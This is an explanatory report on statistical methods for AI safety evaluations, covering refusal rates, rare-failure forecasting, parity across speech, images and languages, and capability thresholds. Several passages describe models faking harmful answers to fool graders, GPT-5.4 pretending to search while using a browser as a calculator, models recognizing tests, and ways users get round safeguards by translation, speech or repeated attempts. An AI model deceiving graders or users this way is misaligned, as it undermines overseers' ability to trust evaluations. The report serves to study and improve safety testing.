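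Human labels can also be disputed. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) is a company's benchmark of whether AI agents hold back from unsafe actions at work. Models wrongly approved 1.0% of the unsafe actions according to the benchmark's own labels, but only 0.36% when the majority view of three other human raters replaced those labels. That difference hardly matters at a target of 95%, but it matters a lot if the developer claims a failure rate below 0.5%.

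### Answers that only look harmful

Graders face a different difficulty when a model responds to a harmful request with something that looks like a dangerous answer but contains deliberate errors. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, call this strategic dishonesty. In one of their examples, the model QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that do not exist.

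The researchers first tested whether models would choose to do this. They gave more than 80 models unmistakably harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, with an example of each. Many models often chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. Among Google's Gemini models, newer and larger ones faked more, but across all developers faking was not reliably related to capability. Training method, step-by-step reasoning and a general tendency to lie did not explain the differences either. Since the prompt offered faking as an option, the experiment does not establish how often models fake unprompted.

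In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to fake harmful answers. They removed the refusals and gave the remaining responses to eight automated graders. All eight accepted fakes as genuinely harmful, and they made this mistake more often with more capable models. Even the two graders designed to consider whether an answer would be useful, as well as whether the model had complied, made it. The original version of LlamaGuard, a grader from Meta, did best, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful content in general, so the result is not a reason to prefer it.

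Finally, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize dishonesty from a model's internal activity. They checked the probe on mathematics problems rewritten to have harmful themes, because the answers to such problems can be verified. In the larger models, the probe distinguished deliberate errors from correct answers fairly well, and in three of them it flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. It failed on small models and on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing. An outsider could not use it on a commercial model, because it needs access to the model's internals.

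In a refusal test, these fakes would count as failures, so they make a model look more dangerous than it is. Taken alone, this makes a false pass less likely, but the reported failure rate no longer shows how dangerous the model is. Two models might both fail 4% of the time, one because it gives out real instructions and the other because it invents chemicals. A developer might then be tempted to dismiss awkward failures as fakes, and would struggle to check without a chemist. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people without the relevant expertise cannot reliably tell a fake recipe from a real one.

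### From a test to a public service

Even if a developer measures the failure rate correctly, a low rate can produce many harmful answers when users send many harmful requests. If users send 50,000 harmful requests a day and the model answers 0.1% of them, it gives about 50 harmful answers a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A developer who tested this model on 300 harmful requests would most likely see no failures.

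One person can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and prompts do not all have the same *p*. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time on an ordinary refusal test. The first answers any harmful prompt one time in a hundred. The second always answers one prompt in a hundred and never answers the rest. Somebody who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of success with the first model but only a 1% chance with the second. But once anyone finds a prompt that works on the second model, they can share it, and it will work every time.

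Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request changes the chance of getting a harmful answer from five small open-weight models. For each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak attempt, they collected one answer by always using the model's most likely next word, then 10,000 answers with the usual random variation. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

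| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

About a quarter of the 313 requests never got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B in 10,000 attempts. If every request had had the same 1.6% chance per attempt, all of them would have got one well before then, so the chance must vary enormously between requests. It also depends on wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

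The 10,000-answer figures are probably somewhat too high, because an automated grader labelled the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave any. The models are also much smaller than the ones behind the main commercial services. Still, one answer per prompt clearly isn't enough to find failures that a prompt triggers only rarely.

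Attempts also depend on each other because people learn from refusals, so the formula understates the risk. Developers can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests, which limits *k*. A refusal test on single prompts measures neither effect.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testing a model on as many prompts as it will receive in use is impractical, so researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the observation that a refused prompt still carries information. A prompt that would get a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts is more worrying than one that would get it once in a billion, although the model will almost certainly refuse either prompt on a single attempt.

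The researchers estimate this chance for each prompt in the test and look at the highest values. Extreme-value statistics, which deals with events like the worst flood in a century, suggests how the highest value should grow with the number of prompts. If *Q*(*n*) is the value that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) should shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger *n*.

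In an invented example, −ln *Q* is 12 for 100 prompts and 9 for 1,000. The riskiest prompt in 100 then has a chance of about 1 in 160,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75, so the forecast chance for the riskiest prompt is about 1 in 850 for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 160 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the single riskiest prompt was that close 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the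 time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. A forecast of one harmful answer a month could mean one every ten months or ten a month. Such a forecast is still more informative than a test with no failures, which sets no lower limit on the risk. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes much more computation. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt.

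OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use by drawing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

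OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its median forecast of how often a problem would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparisons where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, while OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts got 7 right. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

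The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a prespecified statistical test found no overall advantage. The simulation did better where the rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, which OpenAI expects to reduce. All of these results come from OpenAI, which developed the models being tested.

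OpenAI estimates that the simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It can detect bad behaviour that affects thousands of users, but not a rare catastrophic answer, so the company still uses red teaming and targeted tests for such cases.

### Which prompts the result covers

A confidence interval applies only to the population the prompts were drawn from. Suppose an assessor draws 300 questions at random from a provider's bank of 500 and the model refuses them all. The assessor can be 95% confident that the model would wrongly answer no more than three questions in the whole bank. But the provider wrote the bank, so the assessor has no such assurance about questions the provider didn't think of.

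The test result also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model fails on 1% of blunt harmful requests and 12% of disguised ones. In a test with nine blunt requests for every disguised one, its failure rate is 2.1%, and it passes a 95% refusal target. If 60% of the harmful requests in real use are disguised, its failure rate in real use is 7.6%. A test ten times as large with the same mix would only measure the 2.1% more precisely. The developer can recalculate the overall rate if it knows the failure rate for each kind of request and the real mix, but before release it usually has to guess the mix.

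Attackers are harder to allow for because they do not choose prompts at random. They look for whatever works and repeat it. For a developer worried about them, the failure rate on the most effective prompt anyone is likely to find matters more than the average, and a random sample may not include that prompt or anything like it. When testers judge convergence, they also have to consider separately how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

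A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is taking a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A developer therefore cannot assume that the refusal rate on artificial prompts will carry over to real ones, although recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves better during it. Using real conversations seems to be a good way to reduce the problem.

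Past conversations cannot include uses that only a new model makes possible. If the new model can operate a computer and the old one could only chat, nobody will have asked the old one to log in to a stranger's bank account. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, which excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and software built on OpenAI's models. A developer that adds a new tool or group of customers needs to write new test prompts for it, even if the old test gave a narrow confidence interval.

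## Parity across text, images, speech and languages

A test that uses only typed English prompts does not measure how a model handles requests in other forms or languages. Many models now accept pictures and speech, and people use them in dozens of languages. Someone whose typed request fails can try again by photographing it, saying it aloud or translating it. Parity is the requirement that a model's safety performance differ by no more than a stated margin between any two input types or languages.

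### Four ways to write the rule

Let *f*ₜ be the failure rate on text and *f*ₛ the failure rate on speech. A developer could require any of the following:

- equal rates: *f*ₛ = *f*ₜ
- a maximum difference: *f*ₛ − *f*ₜ ≤ *d*
- a maximum ratio: *f*ₛ / *f*ₜ ≤ *k*
- a minimum refusal rate *m* for every input type: 1 − *f*ₜ ≥ *m* and 1 − *f*ₛ ≥ *m*

The minimum is not strictly a form of parity, because it never compares one input type with another, but it is the main alternative.

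Suppose a model refuses 99.0% of harmful requests in text and 97.5% in speech. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, but the model fails 2.5 times as often in speech (2.5% of requests) as in text (1.0%). The table applies the four rules to this model and three others, assuming we know the true rates.

| Refusal on text | Refusal on speech | Equal rates | Difference of at most 2 points | Ratio of at most 2 | Both at least 98% |
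| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.0% | 97.5% | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 80.0% | 78.5% | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 70.0% | 70.0% | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The difference is more useful for estimating total harm. In the first row, every 1,000 harmful requests that users speak instead of type produce 15 more harmful answers. The ratio is more useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker, who would need about 100 attempts on average in text but only 40 in speech if attempts were independent. However, the ratio is unstable when failures are rare. One text failure and three speech failures give a ratio of 3, and if there are no text failures the ratio is undefined.

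No test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so a developer should show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. A developer might instead settle for finding no statistically significant difference, but this is a bad rule because a small test makes it easy to pass. With 200 prompts of each type, the difference between two failures on text and five on speech would not be significant, although speech failed 2.5 times as often. With 1,000 separate prompts of each type and the same failure rates, the interval for the 1.5-point gap would run from about 0.4 to 2.6 points, so even that test would not establish that the gap is at most 2 points.

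### How developers build matched tests

If the spoken prompts in a test are harder than the typed ones, a gap in results may come from the prompts rather than from speech. Developers therefore build matched tests. They convert each text prompt into another form without changing its meaning, give both forms to the same version of the model with the same filters, and have the same grader label the responses. Matching also makes the comparison more precise. In the example with 1,000 prompts, if every request that failed in text also failed in speech, the interval would narrow to about 0.7 to 2.3 points.

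For GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI took its text tests on self-harm and on erotic or violent content and replaced up to two words in each prompt with "image synonyms". A picture of a knife, for example, could stand for the word "kill". The purpose was to check that pictures did not offer an easy way around protections built for text. (The screenshots behind OpenAI's 100% target were also matched to text prompts, with the words unchanged.)

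Image synonyms are harder to interpret than screenshots because a picture rarely has only one meaning. If the model interprets a picture of a knife as "cut", the request may become harmless, in which case answering it is not a safety failure. The developer can check the model's interpretation by asking it to write out the sentence in words.

Replacing words one at a time can also miss gaps. OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when the user supplied a picture and no name.

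### GPT-4o's text and speech results

A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could listen and speak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company converted existing text prompts to audio with a speech synthesizer, then graded transcripts of the spoken answers with its usual text classifier. The results for the voice model's text and audio modes were as follows.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
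| --- | --- | --- |
| Not unsafe, overall | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Illegal sexual content | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Does not over-refuse | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Speech did at least as well as text on every measure, and OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over strongly from text to audio. OpenAI set no margin, so its conclusion was an overall judgement of the results. The rounding also makes it impossible to calculate a ratio of failure rates.

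There is also some doubt about these figures, because the main text of OpenAI's PDF version of the same card gives overall safety scores of 0.95 for text and 0.93 for speech, while the PDF's appendix has the higher figures above. The two sets may come from different versions of the test. On the lower figures, speech fails 1.4 times as often as text, so a rule that allowed no gap would fail the model on those figures but pass it on the higher ones.

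OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Synthetic speech may differ from real speech in intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Some text, such as equations and code, does not convert well to speech. A transcript also leaves out non-verbal parts of the answer, such as sound effects or a change of voice. OpenAI tested 27 varied English voices as well as its own preset ones and found no difference in safety behaviour. But it also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe. The table is therefore reasonable evidence of parity for clear speech in a quiet room, but much weaker evidence for noisy or interrupted speech.

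### What system cards compared in 2026

OpenAI addressed one of these limits for its 2026 voice models by testing them with both synthetic speech and real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the models' safeguards as "designed to be on par with the existing safety stack for text models". But the published scores compare the new models only with OpenAI's earlier voice models, so they do not show whether speech is as safe as text.

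The GPT-Live results also illustrate the problem with relying on statistical significance. GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI called a slight regression and not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, the failure rate rose by half, from 12% to 18%. The prompts were difficult, and the earlier models often did badly on them, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

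ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April 2026, has two main layers of safeguards. One filter checks the prompt, and another checks any images the user supplies and the finished picture. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the model prompts designed to produce forbidden images, used an automated grader to identify the images that broke its policy, and calculated how many of them each filter would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before drawing.

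| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image filter caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one filter caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

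The 77.2% and 87.3% are scores for two filters on the same forbidden pictures, not scores for text and image inputs. The card does not report separate results for typed requests and for requests that include an uploaded image, so readers cannot use it to compare the two input types.

The two modes in the table would pass a parity rule applied to the whole product but fail one applied to the filters alone. The final outcomes are almost identical, with unsafe images making up 0.9% of the total in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. But the filters miss forbidden images about three times as often in thinking mode. OpenAI explains that it trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the mode produces far fewer forbidden ones. Those that remain are perhaps harder to detect.

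OpenAI comes closest to claiming parity in its account of biological risks. It tested its image monitor on 772 images in this category and found its recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that are dangerous) "comparable" to those of its text monitors. It did not publish the rates or say how large a gap it would still have considered comparable. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) repeats the claim without a figure. It reports the share of test prompts that led to an unsafe image by category of harm, but not by input type. For the main model, that share ranged from 0% for extremism to 2.86% for wrongdoing.

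None of these three cards includes a parity margin. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists newer cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, so the figures above are one version old.

Google scores text, image and multilingual prompts separately, but it publishes changes from an earlier model instead of the scores. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash of −3.1% for text safety and −2.3% for image safety. The gap between text and images therefore shifted by 0.8 points, but readers cannot work out the new gap without knowing the original one. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format, with changes of at most about a third of a point.

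A developer may also test only one language. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* states that these tests were in English only. Anthropic has tested a later model in seven languages.

### Gaps between languages

Earlier studies found that people could get around a model's safeguards by translating a request into a low-resource language, one with relatively little training text. The difference in safety between high- and low-resource languages now seems to be small for the leading commercial models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. Across 81,900 responses in ten languages, the models responded unsafely to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in high-resource ones such as English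 and Chinese. The two rates were within one percentage point of each other for every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers report that the overall difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). This is puzzling, because with so many responses a gap of that size would normally be far larger than chance would produce. They may have run the test on averages or on a smaller sample. In any case, one failure rate is only about 1.1 times the other.

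Even a high refusal rate can conceal a large ratio. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put different parts of the same prompt in different languages and found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests across nine combinations. The range is only 2.1 points, but the failure rate is about five times as high for the worst combination as for the best. (The researchers warn that a response that is not a refusal need not be unsafe.)

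Smaller open-weight models seem to have larger gaps. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, to check whether models were simply worse at following instructions in lower-resource languages. The models refused fewer harmful requests in those languages but still answered harmless ones. Researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activity, even in the weakest languages. Strengthening a harmfulness signal taken from high-resource languages made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, refuse more harmful requests. The model had apparently detected harm in requests it still answered, so a developer may be able to close some of the gap without teaching the model more of the language.

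An average over all harms can also hide gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) relied on human labels and found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. The researchers also concluded that automated graders still needed human oversight.

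A weak grader can make unequal failure rates look equal. Suppose a model fails on 2% of English requests and 4% of Swahili ones. If the grader catches 90% of the English failures but only 45% of the Swahili ones, the developer will report 1.8% for both.

### Conflicting results for speech

Recent studies disagree about whether speech is less safe than text. *RedVox* (2026) compared text, speech, and text accompanied by non-speech audio. Speech was the least safe, with unsafe or controversial responses to between 10% and 44% of requests, depending on the model. Adding silence or noise to a written request also made open models less safe, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. The written request was unchanged, so errors in recognising speech cannot explain the drop.

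*VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusals carried over to speech with little loss. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clear speech, so it failed to refuse more than twice as often in text. *RedVox* used different prompts and models and counted controversial responses as well as unsafe ones, which may explain some of the disagreement. A developer probably cannot assume that either result holds for its own model. It also needs to check whether text is less safe than speech, because a rule that only requires speech to be as safe as text would have missed the gap in Gemini 3 Pro.

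### Where parity gives the wrong answer

A model can achieve parity by performing equally badly across modalities and languages. The model in the earlier table that refuses 70% of requests in both text and speech passes every comparison. The MultiJail results are a real example, with failure rates that differ by only 2.3 points but are both above 20%.

A developer can also close a gap by making the better side worse. Suppose users send 40,000 harmful requests in text and 10,000 in speech, and the model refuses 99.0% of the text requests and 97.5% of the speech requests. It gives 400 harmful answers in text and 250 in speech, or 650 in total. If the developer lets refusal on text drop to 97.5%, the rates are equal, but the total rises to 1,250. Or the developer could make the model refuse nearly everything people say aloud. This would hurt people who rely on speech because they cannot easily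 type, so a parity rule should also cover over-refusal, as OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4o did.

Some requests that include an image have no text-only counterpart. If someone uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks "Who is this?", neither the question nor the photograph is harmful, but an answer could help a stalker. Similarly, "Put her in a bikini" may be a harmless edit to a cartoon character but an abusive one to a photograph of a colleague. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 analyses prompts and input images together to catch malicious edits. Converting text tests into images would not produce these cases, so developers have to write them separately and set a minimum pass rate for them.

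Speech has such cases too. GPT-4o might have been able to identify people from their voices, so OpenAI trained it to refuse these requests, and the share it correctly refused rose from 83% to 98%. The same words can also call for different responses depending on the speaker. An adult and a child might both ask for a romantic story about themselves, and only the recording would show that one of them sounds about ten. A matched test could count the model's correct refusal of the child as a gap. OpenAI's red teamers included childlike voices in their tests of GPT-Live.

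Finally, a gap in refusal rates can arise because the model misunderstands some requests. Suppose a model receives the same 1,000 harmful requests in text and in speech. It understands all of the text requests but mishears 100 of the spoken ones and gives harmless, unrelated answers to them. If it refuses 99% of the requests it understands, its refusal rate is 99% in text and 89.1% in speech (891 of 1,000). But it gives ten harmful answers in text and only nine in speech.

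*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali for four open-weight models. For three of them, most Somali responses were off-topic, incoherent or otherwise impossible to label as a refusal or an answer. The researchers therefore did not treat the drop in refusals from English to Somali as a measure of harmful compliance. Such a model is still not reliably safe in Somali, because a later version may understand the language better and give useful answers to harmful requests.

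A developer can separate the two causes by counting harmful answers as well as refusals, and by reporting refusal rates for the requests that the model understood. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a "comprehension-aware" refusal rate for two audio models. The developer should still report the misunderstandings, because they can cause over-refusal. If a model interprets "bake a bun" as "make a gun" when it is spoken in an unfamiliar accent, people with that accent will get refusals that other users do not.

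### What parity adds to a minimum rate

A minimum standard for every input type and language is the more important protection. If safeguards fail 2.5% of the time on speech, better performance on text doesn't stop an attacker from using speech.

A parity rule is useful even when a model exceeds that minimum. A model that refuses 99.99% of harmful requests in text and 99.9% in speech would easily meet a 98% minimum, but it fails ten times as often in speech, which suggests that some protection has not carried over. The developer might find a filter that reads only typed text and fix it before somebody exploits it. A parity rule also becomes stricter as the model improves, unlike a fixed minimum, which somebody has to raise. And it protects users who would otherwise get a less safe product because of their language, such as a Somali speaker who asks about suicide and needs the same care as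 an English speaker.

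## When test scores no longer settle the decision

Refusal targets and parity rules concern a model's safeguards. Developers also test what a model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. A score on one of these capability tests often triggers further review instead of deciding the release.

Suppose that anyone able to grow a dangerous pathogen could also answer at least 60 of 100 textbook questions. A model that answers only 20 is not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. A model that answers 85 may be dangerous, or it may know the textbook and still be no use in a laboratory. Anthropic calls tests like this "rule-out" evaluations, because a low score can rule out a danger but a high score can't establish it. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows whether they are below a threshold. The developer then needs a harder test or another way to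 decide.

### From a score to a decision at OpenAI and Meta

When a model's test score reaches a preset level, OpenAI then decides by holistic judgement whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

Meta publishes a longer procedure. For each new model, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and checks during development whether the new one is performing as expected. Meta has no fixed set of tests. It will typically test a model that turns out to write code well for usefulness in cyberattacks, but may skip those tests for a weaker one.

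Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, then judge whether the model could "substantially contribute" to any of the company's threat scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software much faster or more cheaply than human experts, who would need a month or more to find them. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then use this assessment to rate the model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Meta calls these ratings risk thresholds, although they are categories, not scores. Meta can release a high-risk model only with safeguards that it has shown to be sufficient, and a critical rating also restricts further development. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the remaining risk, usually by working through the threat scenarios again, and the decision goes back to the same two executives.

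Meta has therefore fixed one of the three parts of a quantitative criterion, the consequence, and left the measure and the threshold open. It has published what happens to a high-risk model, but not what test result makes a model high-risk. This lets Meta drop a saturated test without rewriting its policy, but it also prevents outsiders from predicting which tests a new model will face or checking whether the two executives rated it correctly.

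### How Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew its tests

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy tied tests to thresholds more tightly. The company had to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of required protections, applied to each model for each kind of danger. A model would cross one threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worried that such a model might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up.

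Anthropic had built research tasks to show that its models were still below this threshold. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) includes the following results.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with an experimental scaffold) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
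| Get better results from a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.6124 |

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result on the first task when it used a new scaffold. This suggested to Anthropic that better tools might bring out abilities the other tests had missed.

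The model fell short on two of the seven rows. Anthropic still concluded that the tests were saturated or close to it, and did not use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was probably the cautious choice. Anthropic estimated that the compiler task would take a person about 40 hours, and a competent junior researcher might well fail it too.

Opus 4.6 also fell short on a test for a lower threshold while passing most of the tests for the higher one. Anthropic's test for the lower threshold used 45 difficult software problems, and the model solved 21.24 on average, just under the 22.5 required.

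Anthropic ran each task 30 times, usually reported the best result, and counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. A high score on these tasks counts against the model, so picking the best of several snapshots makes it look less safe than it is, whereas in a refusal test the same choice would make it look safer.

In biology, Anthropic still had a test that could rule out the next threshold, but it had changed the cutoff. The test was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally registered an average below 4.5 as an important sign of increasing capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the cutoff to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people would meet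 in a real laboratory. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both cutoffs.

The lower threshold could make a difference to a later model. The average fell from 8.4 with Claude Opus 4 to 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and another drop of that size would take it to 2.8, below the old threshold but above the new one. (The comparison is rough, because participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.) Experts may have had good reasons for the lower figure, but a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can revise it between models.

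### The survey of 16 staff

Because the research tasks were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had a better than even chance of being able to take over a junior researcher's whole job within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

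Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several of them had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

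The respondents also estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for an entry-level job, since with some help it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But respondents said it struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, lost track of large codebases and lacked taste.

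Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure in the survey, because heavy users of the model may have work that is unusually easy to automate. The company acknowledged a drawback, which is that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. It had set no pass mark for the survey. It expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers across most of the company's teams, and it left the decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

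They concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though Anthropic described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model". A model above the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own were acceptably low. Anthropic wrote this argument as a precaution and published it on 10 February, shortly after the launch. Whether the model had crossed the threshold then mattered less in practice, because Anthropic was treating it much as if it had.

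Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 might use its access to an organization to tamper with that organization's work, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic argues that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that extensive testing found no sign of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

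This document was written partly to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the model could do, but it relies partly on other judgements instead. For instance, Anthropic's researchers believed that their training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but they had no precise definition of "narrow". They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task for this danger, and none of the tasks it managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100. These scores quantify the researchers' intuition, but their accuracy depends on Claude's judgement.

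### What METR accepted and what it disputed

Anthropic made a later version of the same argument, with the same conclusion, in its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers the risks from all its models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the report's section on automated research. It wrote one review of the text as it stood and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first.

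METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use with no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any field of research that matters for these risks. Much of this additional evidence appeared only after the release.

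Most of the objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concern the survey. A central one is that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 0.1%, and that difference is enormous for a danger this serious. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

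The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction described it to staff as a main input to the decision on that level. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing a minor problem, although it could lead people to understate what the model could do.

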